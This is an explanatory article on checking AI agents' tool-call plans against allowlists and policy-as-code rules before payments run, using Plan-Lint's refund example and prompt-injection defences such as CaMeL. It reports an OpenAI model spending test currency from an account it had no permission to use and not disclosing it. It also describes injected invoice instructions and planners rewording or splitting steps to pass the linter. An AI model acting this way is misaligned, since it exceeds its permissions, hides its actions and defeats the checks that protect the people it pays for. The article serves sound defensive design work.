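# Checking AI agents' plans against a list of permitted tools before they run, in financial workflows

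## Agents that propose payments, and rules written as code

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal by calling software tools, often over several steps. A tool is a named function that other software runs at the agent's request, such as `payments.transfer`, which moves money between accounts. IMDA, Singapore's regulator for media and digital technology, distinguishes agents from generative AI by their ability to take actions on a person's behalf. In a finance department, the action may be a payment, and money sent to the wrong account is hard to get back.

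Developers have built plan linters as one control for such agents. The agent first lists every tool call it proposes. The linter then checks the list against a written policy and blocks the plan if any step breaks a rule. The simplest rule is a list of permitted tools. The documentation for plan-lint, an open-source linter of this kind, includes a worked example of a customer refund.

### From a request to a plan

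Suppose a support worker types "refund this customer". The developer has already told the model each tool's name, purpose and arguments. The model outputs a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and fills in its arguments. No money moves until a surrounding program reads that text and runs the function. The program then returns the result to the model. Because the model has no connection to the payment system, a check between the tool call and the function can stop the payment.

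Many agents work in a loop, which hoop.dev's *Policy as Code for Agent Loops* defines as a program that calls an outside service, processes the response and uses it to make the next request. A refund agent of this type looks up the account and reads the result before choosing its second call. Nobody can review its whole plan beforehand, because the agent chooses most of its steps as it runs.

Other agents first write a plan, which is a machine-readable list of all the tool calls they propose. A planner, usually a language model, writes the plan, and an executor runs the steps. A linter checks the plan before the executor runs it. In the sample code on Plan-Lint's home page, the agent generates a plan, the linter validates it, and the agent executes it only if the result is valid. Bernstein, a tool for running agents, also validates a plan file before it schedules the steps.

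Plan-Lint's *Plan Structure* sets out the format in JSON, a plain-text notation for structured data. Every step needs an identifier, a tool name and a set of arguments. A step may also list the earlier steps it depends on, and the plan may open with a goal in ordinary English for human readers. A payment step, with two of its arguments left out, looks like this:

```
{ "id": "step2",
  "tool": "payments.transfer",
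  "parameters": { "to_account": "ACC-123", "amount": 500.00 },
  "depends_on": ["step1"] }
```

It comes from the refund plan in Plan-Lint's *Finance Agent System*, which has four steps and the goal "Process customer refund".

| Step | Tool | What the call would do | Depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| step1 | `db.query_ro` | Read the balance of the customer's account | nothing |
| step2 | `payments.transfer` | Move $500 from the company's main account to the customer | step1 |
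| step3 | `notify.email` | Tell the customer that the refund has gone through | step2 |
| step4 | `db.write` | Mark the refund request as completed | step2 |

The dependencies keep the email and the database update from running before the transfer, but the plan has no branches. Step 1 fetches a balance that no later step uses, so the transfer is for $500 whatever the balance is. An agent working in a loop could look at the account, notice something odd and stop. A planner has to choose every step before it sees any results, because the plan has to be reviewed before it runs.

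The format allows placeholders for values that cannot be known at planning time. In another example from Plan-Lint, the first step looks up a customer's email address and the second sends a statement to `{{step1.result.email}}`. The executor fills in the address after the first step runs, so a linter can read every tool name in advance but not every value.

### How an agent comes to propose a wrong payment

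The first cause is model error. A model might write 5000 when a clerk asks for a refund of $50.00, or issue the same refund twice. Documentation on Mintlify, a host for software manuals, recommends human approval for any transfer above $10,000 and lists wrong amounts, changed recipients and duplicate payments among its reasons. Model error also includes errors of judgement. According to Engadget's *An OpenAI research agent 'stole' test Ethereum to finish a coding task*, a model in training at OpenAI spent test currency from an account it had no permission to use and did not disclose it. The currency had no value outside testing, and no attacker had prompted the model to take it.

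In prompt injection, an attacker puts text in the data an agent reads to make the agent follow the attacker's instructions. An invoice might include, in tiny print, an instruction to send the money to a new account. An agent with orders to pay the invoice then proposes a transfer to that account. This can work because the model receives its orders and the invoice as one stream of text and has no reliable way to tell which words have authority. tianpan.co's *Policy-as-Code for Agents* (2026) describes the result as a "confused deputy", meaning that the agent uses its own legitimate permissions on behalf of a third party.

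Six banks, including Bank of America, ING and NatWest, published principles for agents in commerce in September 2026. According to PYMNTS's *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side* (2026), the banks wrote that consumers fear agents will buy the wrong thing or spend too much, and also fear losing money to scams.

### What finance firms let agents do

Fintech News Singapore lists initiating payments, submitting trading orders and approving credit applications as possible uses of AI agents. In practice, firms allow a much narrower range of uses, at least in the United Kingdom, according to the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). The report is based on a survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how financial firms behave.

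The law firm Lewis Silkin summarised the results in *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). About 80% of respondents had deployed agents, and a further 14% planned to within a year. Most of these agents recommend an action and leave a person to decide on it and carry it out. Only 2% of respondents had agents with broad autonomy. Fewer than 10% expected agents to initiate payments, execute trades or approve customer outcomes, even counting planned deployments.

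These percentages have a small base. Although 196 firms answered the survey, Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) states that the 80% figure comes from the 105 full-survey respondents and that the results describe the participating firms, not the whole sector. If the 2% figure has the same base, it represents about two firms.

BNY, a large American custody bank, takes a cautious approach. When a client writes in about a transfer that has not settled, an agent can read the message, pull the records and draft a reply, which a human manager reviews before it goes out. PYMNTS's *Banks Put AI Agents Through Performance Reviews* (2026) reports that the bank's open payment investigations fell by nearly 80%. However, PYMNTS takes its description of the agent from a case study by Microsoft, which sells AI software to businesses, and the fall does not show how much of the work the agent did.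 In IT Brew's *AI agents with access to your bank account and credit card*, Agustin Huerta of the software company Globant similarly says that agents retrieve records, summarise and draft, but that few organisations give them much freedom to act.

Customer refunds may be an exception. The software vendor Fin advertises a customer-service agent that checks an order in the shop's records, applies the return policy, calculates a partial credit and issues the refund through the payment company Stripe, all without a human. This is the vendor's own description, and it doesn't include how many merchants let the agent issue refunds this way.

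Banks have been stricter with agents that customers bring from outside. In October 2026 JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup and Charles Schwab said they do not let such agents act inside customer accounts, according to National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026). Wells Fargo permits them at the customer's own risk. JPMorgan and Citigroup still allow read-only access to account data through approved channels. Bank of America wants a human to approve money leaving an account, as The Paypers' *Citi and BofA restrict AI agent access to accounts* (2026) reports. Safety is only part of the motive. An agent that moves idle cash to higher-interest accounts would also deprive the banks of low-interest deposits, and Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts* found no confirmed reports of customers losing money.

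Merchants are divided about how much to delegate. GoCardless' *What businesses really think about agentic payments* (2026) surveyed 300 UK businesses and found that 40% wanted to approve every payment action themselves, while 21% would accept capped standing permission for recurring payments. Asked what an agent should never do without explicit approval, 29% named refunds. GoCardless sells payment services and has an interest in the results, but even the respondents more willing to delegate wanted a rule or a limit.

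In July 2026, Singapore's central bank proposed a way to apply such rules in a white paper, *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime*, which it developed with eight companies including HSBC, JPMorganChase and Visa. Software checks each action an agent proposes against the applicable rules. It then allows the action, allows it but flags it for review, holds it for a human, or blocks it, according to PYMNTS's *Your Bank's AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip*. The white paper is not binding guidance, and it assumes that a firm has put its rules into a form that software can apply.

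### Policy as code

Policy as code means keeping rules in a machine-readable file that people can version and test and that software evaluates. Many agent developers start instead with an instruction in the model's prompt, such as "never refund more than $500". According to tianpan.co, the model interprets the prompt but nothing enforces it, so an unusual input can lead the model to break the rule in a transcript that looks ordinary. A rule in a separate file does not depend on the model to follow it, as long as another program enforces it. Security staff can also review the file, and an auditor can check which version was in force on a given day.

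The simplest policy files use YAML, a plain-text settings format that most programmers can read easily. YAML works well for listing tool names but less well for expressing conditions, which is why dedicated policy languages exist. An example from tianpan.co is a refund tool that an agent may call only if the order belongs to the right customer organisation, is less than thirty days old and totals under $500, and the person behind the request is authorised to issue refunds.

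Open Policy Agent, or OPA, is a general-purpose program for evaluating such rules. Despite its name it has nothing to do with AI agents: three engineers created it in 2016, according to CodiLime's *Why use Open Policy Agent for your AI agents*, to take authorisation rules out of individual applications. An application sends OPA a description of a request, OPA returns a decision, and the application has to act on it. Authors write the rules in a language called Rego, which is closer to a database query than to a list of settings and takes some learning. A rule that permits only listed tools is short:

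```
default allow := false
allow if input.tool in data.permitted_tools
```

The first line sets the answer to no. The second changes it to yes if the requested tool is on the list. The list is stored outside the rule, so a finance team can add a tool without changing the logic. *Open Policy Agent best practices for a secure deployment* (2025), from CNCF, the foundation that hosts the project, recommends this separation of policy logic from the data it uses.

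Cedar is a newer open-source language from Amazon Web Services with a deliberately small grammar. Its statements permit or forbid actions, and their order doesn't matter. Cedar refuses any request that no statement permits, and a forbid statement overrides a permit statement. An example policy in a Microsoft tutorial permits reading data and forbids deleting files. It would also stop an agent from sending money, since no statement permits that. The forbid statement would keep file deletion blocked even if a colleague later added a statement permitting everything. According to tianpan.co, Amazon added Cedar in March 2026 to its own service for running agents, where it checks every tool call.

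### Linting, allowlists and denylists

Programmers have long used linters, which read source code without running it and flag probable mistakes, such as an undefined variable. A linter cannot check what a user will type once the program is running, but it takes little computation and catches many errors before they do damage. A plan linter applies the same idea to an agent's plan. One such tool is auditable-ai's *PRE*, which its developers call a "design-time spell-check for agent plans". It issues only warnings, for instance when a plan includes a payment whose amount no earlier step has read. Another tool, Plan-Lint, returns a pass or a fail. A linter that guards payments has to run each time an agent writes a new plan, which can happen with every request, whereas source code may run a thousand times after one check.

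The linter can enforce either an allowlist, which names the only tools an agent may use, or a denylist, which names the tools it may not use. For example, if an agent has the tools `db.query_ro`, `notify.email` and `payments.transfer`, an allowlist containing only `db.query_ro` lets it read the database and nothing more. A denylist containing only `payments.transfer` also blocks the transfer, but it lets the agent send email as well as read the database, because it permits every tool it doesn't name.

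The allowlist follows a general principle called deny by default, which means the software refuses any request that matches no permission. Cedar builds this into the language, but in Rego the author has to write it, as in the first line of the rule above. Finance teams tend to start from this principle because a tool nobody thought about might move money.

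## How a plan linter checks each step against the list of permitted tools

A plan linter compares the tool name in each step of a plan with the allowlist in the policy file. If any name is missing from the allowlist, the whole plan fails and the executor should run none of it. The linter compares text without using a language model, so the same plan and policy always give the same result.

Plan-Lint, a small Python package, combines this comparison with several other checks. Its release on PyPI, the public index of Python software, is version 0.0.3. Its documentation contradicts itself in places, including on a point that determines whether the refund plan passes.

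### The subset test

Let *T* be the set of tool names in a plan and *A* the set of names on the allowlist. The plan passes only if *T* is a subset of *A*:

*T* ⊆ *A*

This means that every name in *T* is also in *A*. Put another way, if we take the names in the plan and remove those on the list, nothing should remain. An example in Plan-Lint's *Policy Formats* does exactly this in Rego, OPA's policy language. It collects the tools that are not on the list and checks that there are zero of them. A shortened version in current Rego syntax looks like this:

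```
permitted := {"db.query_ro", "db.write", "notify.email"}

unlisted contains step.tool if {
    some step in input.plan.steps
    not step.tool in permitted
}

default allow := false
allow if count(unlisted) == 0
```

The middle block goes through the steps and collects every tool name not in `permitted`. The last line allows the plan if the collection is empty.

A plan of any length fails if it includes a single unlisted tool. The set *T* does not record order or repetition, so a plan that sends one email produces the same *T* as a plan that sends forty. The test also ignores arguments, so it treats a transfer of $5 the same as a transfer of $5 million. Other rules have to check order, repetition and arguments.

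Adding a tool's name to the list cannot make a passing plan fail. Developers therefore find out when the list is too short, because plans start failing, but nothing alerts them when it is too long.

The linter compares whole names, so it treats `payments.transfer.small` and `payments.transfer` as unrelated, even though the first looks like a kind of the second to a human reader. A tool's name also doesn't guarantee what the tool can do. The "ro" in `db.query_ro` stands for read-only, but it is accurate only if whoever set up the tool connected it to a database account that cannot write.

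Developers can add their own rules in Python to check more than a tool's name. A sample rule on Plan-Lint's PyPI page searches database queries for INSERT, UPDATE and DELETE and reports an error if it finds any of them. It applies only to tools whose names begin with `sql.`, so it would skip the refund plan's `db.query_ro`. It would also reject a harmless query that reads a column called `updated_at`, because the column's name contains "update".

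### From plan file to verdict

The allowlist test is one stage in a longer sequence. In pseudocode:

```
plan = parse(plan_file)              # an error here ends the check
check_schema(plan)                   # so does an error here
errors = []

for each step in plan:
    if step.tool is not in allow_tools:          add TOOL_DENY
    if an argument is outside its bounds:        add BOUND_VIOLATION
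    if an argument matches a forbidden pattern:  add RAW_SECRET

if the plan has more than max_steps steps:       add MAX_STEPS_EXCEEDED
if steps depend on each other in a circle:       add LOOP_DETECTED

return verdict, risk score and errors
```

The codes in capitals come from Plan-Lint's *Types API*, which also defines the six fields of a policy. The values in the right-hand column are from the policy that accompanies the refund plan.

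| Field | What the author writes | Value in the finance policy |
|---|---|---|
| `allow_tools` | The names a plan may use | Five names |
| `bounds` | The lowest and highest value of an argument | $0.01 to $1,000 for a small transfer |
| `deny_tokens_regex` | Text patterns that may not appear | Five patterns, including "DROP TABLE" and "password" |
| `max_steps` | The largest number of steps | 10 |
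| `risk_weights` | A number for each kind of violation | 0.9 for an unauthorised tool |
| `fail_risk_threshold` | The score at which a plan fails | 0.5 |

The linter parses the text of the plan into data, then checks the data against a schema, which describes the fields a plan must have and the type of value each field takes. Plan-Lint's *Loader API* has a default schema, and a developer can supply another. A step without a tool name should fail at this stage, since the linter would have nothing to compare with the list of permitted tools.

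According to Plan-Lint's *API Reference Overview*, the package responds to a malformed plan by raising an exception instead of returning an ordinary verdict. An exception is an error that halts a Python program unless other code handles it. The code around the linter therefore has to treat an exception as a refusal. If it logged the error and carried on to the executor, the malformed plan would run unchecked.

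In Plan-Lint's *Rules API*, the function that checks tool names takes a step, the list of permitted names and the step's position in the plan. It returns an error if the step's tool is not on the list. The examples count positions from zero, so an error about the second step has position 1.

A policy identifies each bound on an argument by the tool's name and the argument's name, joined with a dot. For example, `payments.transfer.amount: [0.01, 1000.00]` limits the `amount` argument of `payments.transfer` to between 0.01 and 1000.00. One example in the Plan-Lint documentation uses a bound to limit an email to 100 recipients, and the sample policy on PyPI lets an agent cut prices by up to 40% but not raise them.

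The allowlist denies tools by default, but an argument with no bound can take any value, so forgetting to set a bound on an amount permits every amount. A placeholder can also get past a bound. If the amount is still `{{step1.result.amount}}` when the linter reads the plan, there is no number to test. The Rego examples first try to convert the amount to a number. That conversion fails on a placeholder, and with OPA's normal settings the rule then reports no violation.

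The finance policy's `deny_tokens_regex` field lists five forbidden regular expressions, which are search patterns for text. Two of them, "DROP TABLE" and "1=1", are typical of SQL injection, in which an attacker inserts extra commands into a database query. The others are "password", "secret" and "apikey".

This part of the policy is a denylist, so it catches only what its author thought of. It also catches harmless text. For example, a refund email that includes "we will never ask for your password" would fail. Punctuation needs care because it has special meanings in regular expressions. Plan-Lint's *Rule Types* includes the pattern `||` to detect chained shell commands, but as a regular expression it matches any text.

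The step limit roughly caps how much one plan can do. The linter also checks for circular dependencies, which are steps that wait for each other. If step 2 waits for step 4 and step 4 waits for step 2, neither can start.

The linter returns a status of PASS, WARN or ERROR, a risk score and a list of errors. Each error has a code, a readable message and usually the position of the step. The risk score is the sum of the violations' weights, as Plan-Lint's *Risk Scoring* explains, and a plan is valid if its score is below the threshold. An unlisted tool therefore fails the plan by itself only if its weight reaches the threshold. This is looser than the subset test. In the finance policy, the weight is 0.9 and the threshold is 0.5, so one unlisted tool is enough to fail the plan.

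### The refund plan against the finance policy

The finance policy in the Plan-Lint documentation permits five tools: `db.query_ro`, `db.write`, `payments.transfer.small`, `notify.email` and `audit.log`.

| Step | Tool in the plan | On the list? | Bounds and patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| step1 | `db.query_ro` | Yes | No bound applies and no pattern matches |
| step2 | `payments.transfer` | No | The $1,000 limit belongs to another name |
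| step3 | `notify.email` | Yes | No bound applies and no pattern matches |
| step4 | `db.write` | Yes | No bound applies and no pattern matches |

The plan is within the ten-step limit and has no circular dependencies, but it fails at step 2 when the linter matches tools by exact name. The policy attaches both its permission and its $1,000 limit to `payments.transfer.small`, a name the plan never uses, so the $500 refund fails even though it is well below the limit.

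The policy's author evidently wanted small refunds to pass, because the file has an extra rule that connects the two names:

```
tool_patterns:
  payments.transfer.small:
    pattern: "payments.transfer"
    conditions:
      - "parameters.amount <= 1000.0"
```

Plan-Lint's *Custom Rule Development* describes the new name as a "virtual tool type". Because step 2 calls `payments.transfer` for no more than $1,000, a linter that implements the rule would treat it as a call to `payments.transfer.small`. That name is on the list and $500 is within its bounds, so the plan would pass. A transfer of $5,000 would not meet the condition, so it would keep its original name and fail as an unlisted tool before the linter applied the upper bound.

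Version 0.0.3 probably does not implement this rule. The policy type in Plan-Lint's API documentation has the six fields in the table above, and `tool_patterns` is not one of them. The function that checks tool names receives only a list of names, so it cannot apply a condition on the amount, and Plan-Lint documents no other function that would. The page that explains `tool_patterns` omits it from its table of available rules, and the sample policy on PyPI does not use it.

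Another page of the Plan-Lint documentation has a section on special tool patterns, which describes prefixes such as `payments.` that help the linter choose extra security checks. It does not mention translating one tool name into another. The refund plan therefore fails under the documented interface, but API documentation is weaker evidence than source code, and a developer could settle the question by running the example.

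A team could avoid the problem by writing `payments.transfer` in both `allow_tools` and `bounds`, as several other examples in the documentation do. Both lines have to change, because if the team adds `payments.transfer` to the list but leaves the bound under the old name, transfers of any size will pass.

A team could also write the policy in Rego, which can test the tool and the amount together. The sample Rego policy in Plan-Lint's guide to custom rules permits `payments.transfer` up to $1,000, so step 2 of the refund plan would pass. The plan would then fail at step 4 because the policy does not list `db.write`.

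The finance example lists a payment with no matching entry in the audit log as a common violation, but none of the six policy fields can require a plan to include a particular step. Putting `audit.log` on the allowlist only permits a plan to write to the audit log. A Rego rule in the Plan-Lint documentation is meant to require an audit step after each transfer and each database write. The refund plan has one transfer and one database write but no audit step.

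Python rules can also require a plan to include certain steps, but whoever writes the rule has to get the order of the steps right. The example in Plan-Lint's API documentation requires an approval step for every payment, but it checks for an approval that depends on the payment, so the approval would run after the money was sent.

### Where the documentation disagrees

The missing `tool_patterns` field is part of a wider problem. Code on different pages of the documentation uses several incompatible versions of the same interface.

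| Item | One version | Another version |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments of a step | `parameters` | `args` |
| Dependencies of a step | A `depends_on` field | No such field in the step type |
| Policy given to `validate_plan` | A policy object | A list of file names |
| Result of the check | `status` | `valid` |
| Problems found | `errors` | `violations` |
| Command to run | `plan-lint plan.json` | `plan-lint validate --plan plan.json` |
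| Steps in a Rego rule | `input.plan.steps` | `input.steps` |

If Plan-Lint's *Core API* documentation is right, some of these differences would make Python stop with an error before the agent could pay anyone. The finance example passes `validate_plan` a `context` argument that the documented function does not accept, then reads `result.valid`, which is not among the result's documented attributes.

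That `context` argument also contains a $5,000 limit for premium transactions. Even if the function accepted the argument, every customer's limit would stay at $1,000 because the finance policy doesn't refer to the $5,000 limit.

Other differences could go unnoticed. The refund plan puts the amount under `parameters`, while the package's step type expects `args`. A strict schema would reject the plan, but a lenient one might accept it and leave later checks without an amount to check. In Rego, a rule that reads `input.steps` when the steps are under `input.plan.steps` goes through no steps, so it finds no unlisted tools. The allowlist shown earlier would then allow the plan despite its `default allow := false`.

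Plan-Lint uses OPA to check a plan against Rego policies only if the developer turns on the `use_opa` option, which is off by default. One of the documentation's examples, for a payment tool, supplies a Rego policy but leaves the option off. If the default is as documented, OPA would never evaluate those payment rules.

### What happens after a refusal

When the linter refuses the refund plan, no step should run, not even the balance lookup in step 1, which the list permits. The customer still expects a refund, so the program that calls the linter has to handle the refusal.

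When a plan fails the check, the simplest response is to stop. Plan-Lint has sample code for servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting models to tools. In one version, the server returns an error marked `POLICY_VIOLATION`. In another, it returns the web status code 403, which means "forbidden". Both versions include the list of errors. A support worker can then make the refund by hand. Stopping is safe, but it turns every mistake in the policy into manual work. With the finance policy matched by exact name, support workers would have to make every refund by hand.

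The program can also return the errors to the planner and ask for a new plan. Plan-Lint's *Validator API* includes a small web service that returns the position, code and message of each error in a form that other software can read. Returning errors helps the planner correct slips such as a misspelt tool name. It is riskier when the policy forbids the planned action itself, because a language model that has read the error may just reword the step so that it passes. For example, after an error about `payments.transfer`, it might write `payments.transfer.small`, and that plan would pass the allowlist whether or not a tool with that name exists.

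For an amount above the limit, Plan-Lint's documentation suggests either getting extra authorisation or splitting the transaction into smaller amounts. A planner could split the transaction without reducing the total. Developers who return errors to the planner should at least limit the number of attempts and record each one.

A third response is to ask a person. Apache Airflow's *Human-in-the-Loop (HITL) Review For Agentic Operators* describes this process in Airflow, an open-source program for scheduling data jobs. A reviewer can approve an agent's output, reject it or request changes. If they request changes, the model uses the feedback to produce a new version for them to review. The same loop would suit a refused plan, with the linter's errors shown next to the proposed steps.

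Plan-Lint has no status that means "hold this for a person". The closest is WARN, which the documentation defines as a plan that passed with warnings, but the quick-start code in the API overview reports any status other than PASS as a failure. A team that wants human review has to decide which violations require it and write the review step itself.

Terraform, a tool for managing servers and networks, lists the changes it proposes before it makes them, much as an agent lists its tool calls. Spacelift's *Terraform plan policy* divides the rules for checking these changes into "deny" and "warn". A deny rule fails the run automatically, while a warn rule at most marks it for human review. A finance team could similarly use deny rules to block unlisted tools and warn rules to send unusual but permitted transfers to a manager.

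The linter helps only if the agent can't bypass it. Flow AI, which sells software for building agents, gives the planner a tool for storing plans and gives only a separate executor the tool for running them. If a plan needs approval, execution pauses before the plan changes anything. As long as nobody can edit the stored plan, the executor runs the same steps that the manager approved.

### Running the check in a build pipeline

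Software teams use build pipelines, also known as continuous integration, to run automatic checks whenever someone proposes a change to the code. A linter is easy to add to these pipelines. If a plan fails, Plan-Lint returns a non-zero exit code, the standard signal that a command has failed, and the pipeline marks the build as failed.

Plan-Lint has an example for GitHub, the code-hosting site. Whenever a proposed change affects a file in the `plans` folder, GitHub installs the linter and checks every plan in the folder. If any plan has an error, GitHub prints the errors and fails the build.

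Running the linter in the build pipeline suits plans that people write once and reuse, such as the plan for a month-end report. A plan that a model writes in response to a customer's message never goes through that pipeline, so for a refund agent, the linter also has to run between the planner and the executor on every request.

The pipeline is still a good place to test the policy for such an agent. A team can save a refund plan that should pass and a plan that should fail, perhaps one that uses a tool for changing a supplier's bank details, and check both whenever someone edits the policy. The finance example would have failed this test, assuming the package ignores `tool_patterns`. The GitHub workflow would need a small change first, because it starts only when files in the `plans` folder change, and the policy may be stored elsewhere.

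### A linter that looks at data flow

A plan can use only permitted tools and stay within every limit but still make little sense, for example by paying an amount that no earlier step looked up. Plan-Lint's first release listed data-flow analysis among its features, but none of the rule functions in the current API documentation traces a value from one step to the next.

PRE, the plan linter in the auditable package, looks at exactly this. It has no list of permitted tools. According to auditable-ai, the developer gives it a plan in which each step declares what it reads, what it writes and what it has permission to touch. The linter turns these declarations into a graph, with an edge wherever one step uses information that an earlier step produced. It then searches the graph for four kinds of weakness:

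- A step changes something that neither it nor any step it relies on has read.
- A decision relies on a value that may have changed since an earlier step read it.
- A step has permission to touch more than the plan has read.
- An action relies on a value that may be out of date, and no step reads the value again first.

Unlike Plan-Lint, PRE gives no risk score for the plan, on the grounds that declarations alone are not enough evidence for one.

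In the refund plan, suppose the developer declares that step 1 reads the customer's balance and step 2 changes it. PRE tracks how information is used, and step 2 does not use the balance, so PRE would not count step 1 as a basis for the payment and would issue a warning. Step 4 would also get a warning because it marks the refund request as completed, though no step has read that request. Not reading the request is a real weakness, because if another agent had already paid it, none of the four steps would reveal this and the customer would get the money twice.

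auditable's *PRE Examples* has a three-step plan for approving payments. A tool records how thoroughly the company has checked a customer's identity, an approver reads that record, and a ledger tool enters the payment. The approver also has access to the ledger balance, which it never reads. PRE reports five findings, two of them for writing something that no earlier step had read. The developers built the plan to trigger every warning, so the result demonstrates the checks but gives no indication of how often they would find a fault in ordinary plans.

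Warnings about old values matter most when a plan waits for human approval. A supplier's bank details might be correct when the agent reads them on Friday but out of date when a manager approves the payment on Monday. The permitted tools are the same on both days, so checking the plan against the allowlist cannot detect the change. PRE can warn that the plan has no step to read the details again, if the developer has marked them as likely to change.

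PRE depends heavily on such declarations. If a plan declares that a step reads an invoice, the linter cannot confirm that the step will read it or that the invoice is genuine. auditable's *PRE Coverage* lists prompt injection among the things this kind of check cannot detect. It also lists a warning for important changes that no person has reviewed. That warning would be useful for payments, but it is only planned.

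## The case for refusing every unlisted tool before the plan starts

A plan linter with an allowlist refuses any tool that nobody has approved, and it does so before any step has run. A finance team could adopt either of these rules without the other, and the arguments for them are different.

### Why the list names what is permitted

In 1975 the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out eight principles for protecting information in computer systems. One of them, fail-safe defaults, is the same idea as deny by default. They credited the idea to E. Glaser, who suggested it in 1965.

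The argument for an allowlist is that its omissions are easier to notice. Whoever writes a policy will forget something. If an allowlist omits a needed item, the software refuses it, somebody who needs it complains, and the policy's writer adds it. If a denylist omits a harmful item, the software permits it. Ordinary users have no reason to try that item, so the mistake can go unnoticed until someone misuses it.

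For example, a team that leaves `notify.email` off its allowlist will find out the same day, because every refund plan fails. If a team forgets to denylist a tool for changing suppliers' bank details, refunds still go through, and the first sign of trouble may be a supplier asking why its invoice hasn't been paid.

The same reasoning covers tools that did not exist when the author wrote the policy. In *Expose Only the MCP Tools You Choose*, Davies (2026) connected to Stripe's server of tools for agents in June and found eleven, including `create_refund`. Davies warns that a denylist exposes every tool the supplier adds later. The post advertises a filtering product from the software company Zuplo, but Stripe's documentation supports the warning.

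Stripe's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* now lists fifteen tools, and `create_refund` is no longer one of them. Agents create refunds through `stripe_api_write`, a general tool for changing data in Stripe. The list also includes `send_money`, `transfer_money` and `convert_currency`, which move or convert money. In June there were only four write tools, including `create_refund` and `stripe_api_write`, so at least one of the three money tools must be new.

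Suppose a team wanted an agent that could only read data. A denylist of the four write tools from June would leave at least one of the money tools open today. Stripe asks a person to confirm these actions, so the agent might not be able to complete a payment, but the team's own policy would not have blocked it. An allowlist of the seven read tools from June would refuse all three money tools. It would also refuse `get_balance_summary`, a newer tool that only displays balances, until somebody added it to the list.

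This protection is only as precise as the tool names. A refund agent now needs `stripe_api_write`, which can also create coupons and cancel subscriptions, and Stripe warns that one tool name can group several actions. If Stripe adds another action under that name, any allowlist that includes the name will permit that action too. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes the same problem with connectors that are read-only until an update adds a write action, and recommends blocking new actions until their owner has reviewed them. For tools like these, the linter also needs to check the call's arguments.

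Refusing a tool is not always the safe choice. In *Is 'deny access' a valid 'fail-safe default' principle*, Massacci questions denying access by default in connected cars and planes. In finance, most refusals leave the money where it is, and a clerk can pay later. But a fraud-monitoring agent may need a tool that freezes an account, and if the linter refuses that tool, the theft continues. Tools that stop payments should therefore be on the list from the start.

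### What checking the whole plan adds

An allowlist would also work if software checked each tool call just before it ran. The case for checking earlier starts with unfinished transactions.

The sample Rego policy in Plan-Lint's documentation permits the transfer in the refund plan but does not list `db.write`. If software applied that policy one call at a time, the agent would look up the balance, send $500 and email the customer. It would then fail at step 4, which uses `db.write` to mark the request as completed. The request would stay open, and another agent might pay it again. A linter that checked the whole plan against the same policy first would reject it before any money left the company's account.

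Many databases can undo a half-finished series of changes, but an email can't be unsent, and getting a transfer back may depend on the person who received it. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues for its own plan checker on the grounds that an early refusal leaves nothing to undo and saves the cost of the model calls that would have come before a late one. Its example is a security agent that must get approval before it disconnects a computer from the network. If the plan has no approval step, a check at run time detects the omission only after the agent has finished a long investigation.

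Early checking prevents only the interruptions that the policy would cause. If the email server is down when step 3 runs, the refund is still left half done, so the executor needs a way to recover even if the linter has checked the plan.

Satellite operators have a similar reason to check plans early, because they can send corrections only when the satellite is in contact with the ground. Tsai and Chung (2026), in *Ground-Side Mission Plan Compilation with Policy-as-Code Guardrails for Cloud-Native Satellite Platforms*, check mission plans against a schema and ten OPA rules before transmission. According to the paper, an error in a plan's structure can use up the next contact window. The rules describe what a plan must not do, so the paper is a precedent for checking early but not for allowlists.

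### Combinations and missing steps

Some plans are dangerous only because of the tools they combine. Stripe's *Treasury for agents* lists `setup_recipient`, which sets up an account to receive money, and `send_money`, which pays it. A company that pays suppliers has good reasons to permit both. But a plan that uses both could set up a new supplier and pay it before anyone at the company knows the supplier exists.

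The subset test passes such a plan, since both names are on the list. A Rego rule can refuse it:

```
deny contains "plan creates a recipient and sends money" if {
    some a in input.plan.steps
    a.tool == "setup_recipient"
    some b in input.plan.steps
    b.tool == "send_money"
}
```

The rule refuses any plan in which one step creates a recipient and another sends money. It does not check that both steps involve the same recipient, because the new recipient has no identifier until the first step has run. It therefore also refuses harmless plans that add one supplier and pay a different one.

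Software that checks calls individually could catch the combination if it kept a record of earlier calls, but by the time the agent asked for `send_money`, the new recipient would already exist. A linter that checks one plan at a time will miss the combination if the agent creates the recipient in one plan and pays it in another. OpenAI recommends testing combinations of tools as well as each tool alone, because permitted actions can together produce a result nobody intended.

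A complete plan also makes it possible to find a missing step, such as the audit entry that Plan-Lint's Rego example requires after each transfer. A check on the transfer alone cannot tell whether the entry will follow. Nikolaou and colleagues write rules of this kind in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time. In their notation, the audit rule would be:

```
AG( transfer -> AF audit )
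```

`AG` means "at every point on every path through the plan", and `AF` means "eventually, on every path from that point". Together they require an audit entry to follow each transfer, whichever branch the plan takes.

To check the plan against the rule, CaMeLoT converts the plan, a short program in restricted Python, into a diagram of every state it can reach. A program called a model checker then searches the diagram for a path that breaks the rule. If it finds one, CaMeLoT describes the path in ordinary English and prompts the planner to repair the plan. This check is much more elaborate than comparing tool names, and somebody has to write the rules.

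### Fixing the plan before the agent reads untrusted data

CaMeLoT extends CaMeL, a defence against prompt injection from Google DeepMind. CaMeL uses two language models. The first writes the plan from the user's request. The second reads emails, invoices and other untrusted text, but has no tools and can only return values such as a name or an amount. Hidden text in an invoice can't add a transfer to the plan, because the model that writes the plan never reads the invoice.

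The text can still change a value. If the plan already includes a transfer to the account number on the invoice, an attacker only has to change the number. Nikolaou and colleagues give a rule against this:

```
AG( call_send_money -> not (recipient_tainted or amount_tainted) )
```

Here "tainted" means the value comes from an untrusted source. The rule suits a refund, where the account and amount can come from the company's own records. It would block any plan that pays an invoice using the account number printed on it. A finance team would have to take the account number from a vetted supplier record and the amount from a purchase order.

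*SPA* (2026) applies denial by default to data. Its checker goes through the plan once, tracking labels for how confidential and how trustworthy each value is. If a step retrieves an unlabeled value, the whole plan fails, just as a plan that names an unknown tool fails under an allowlist.

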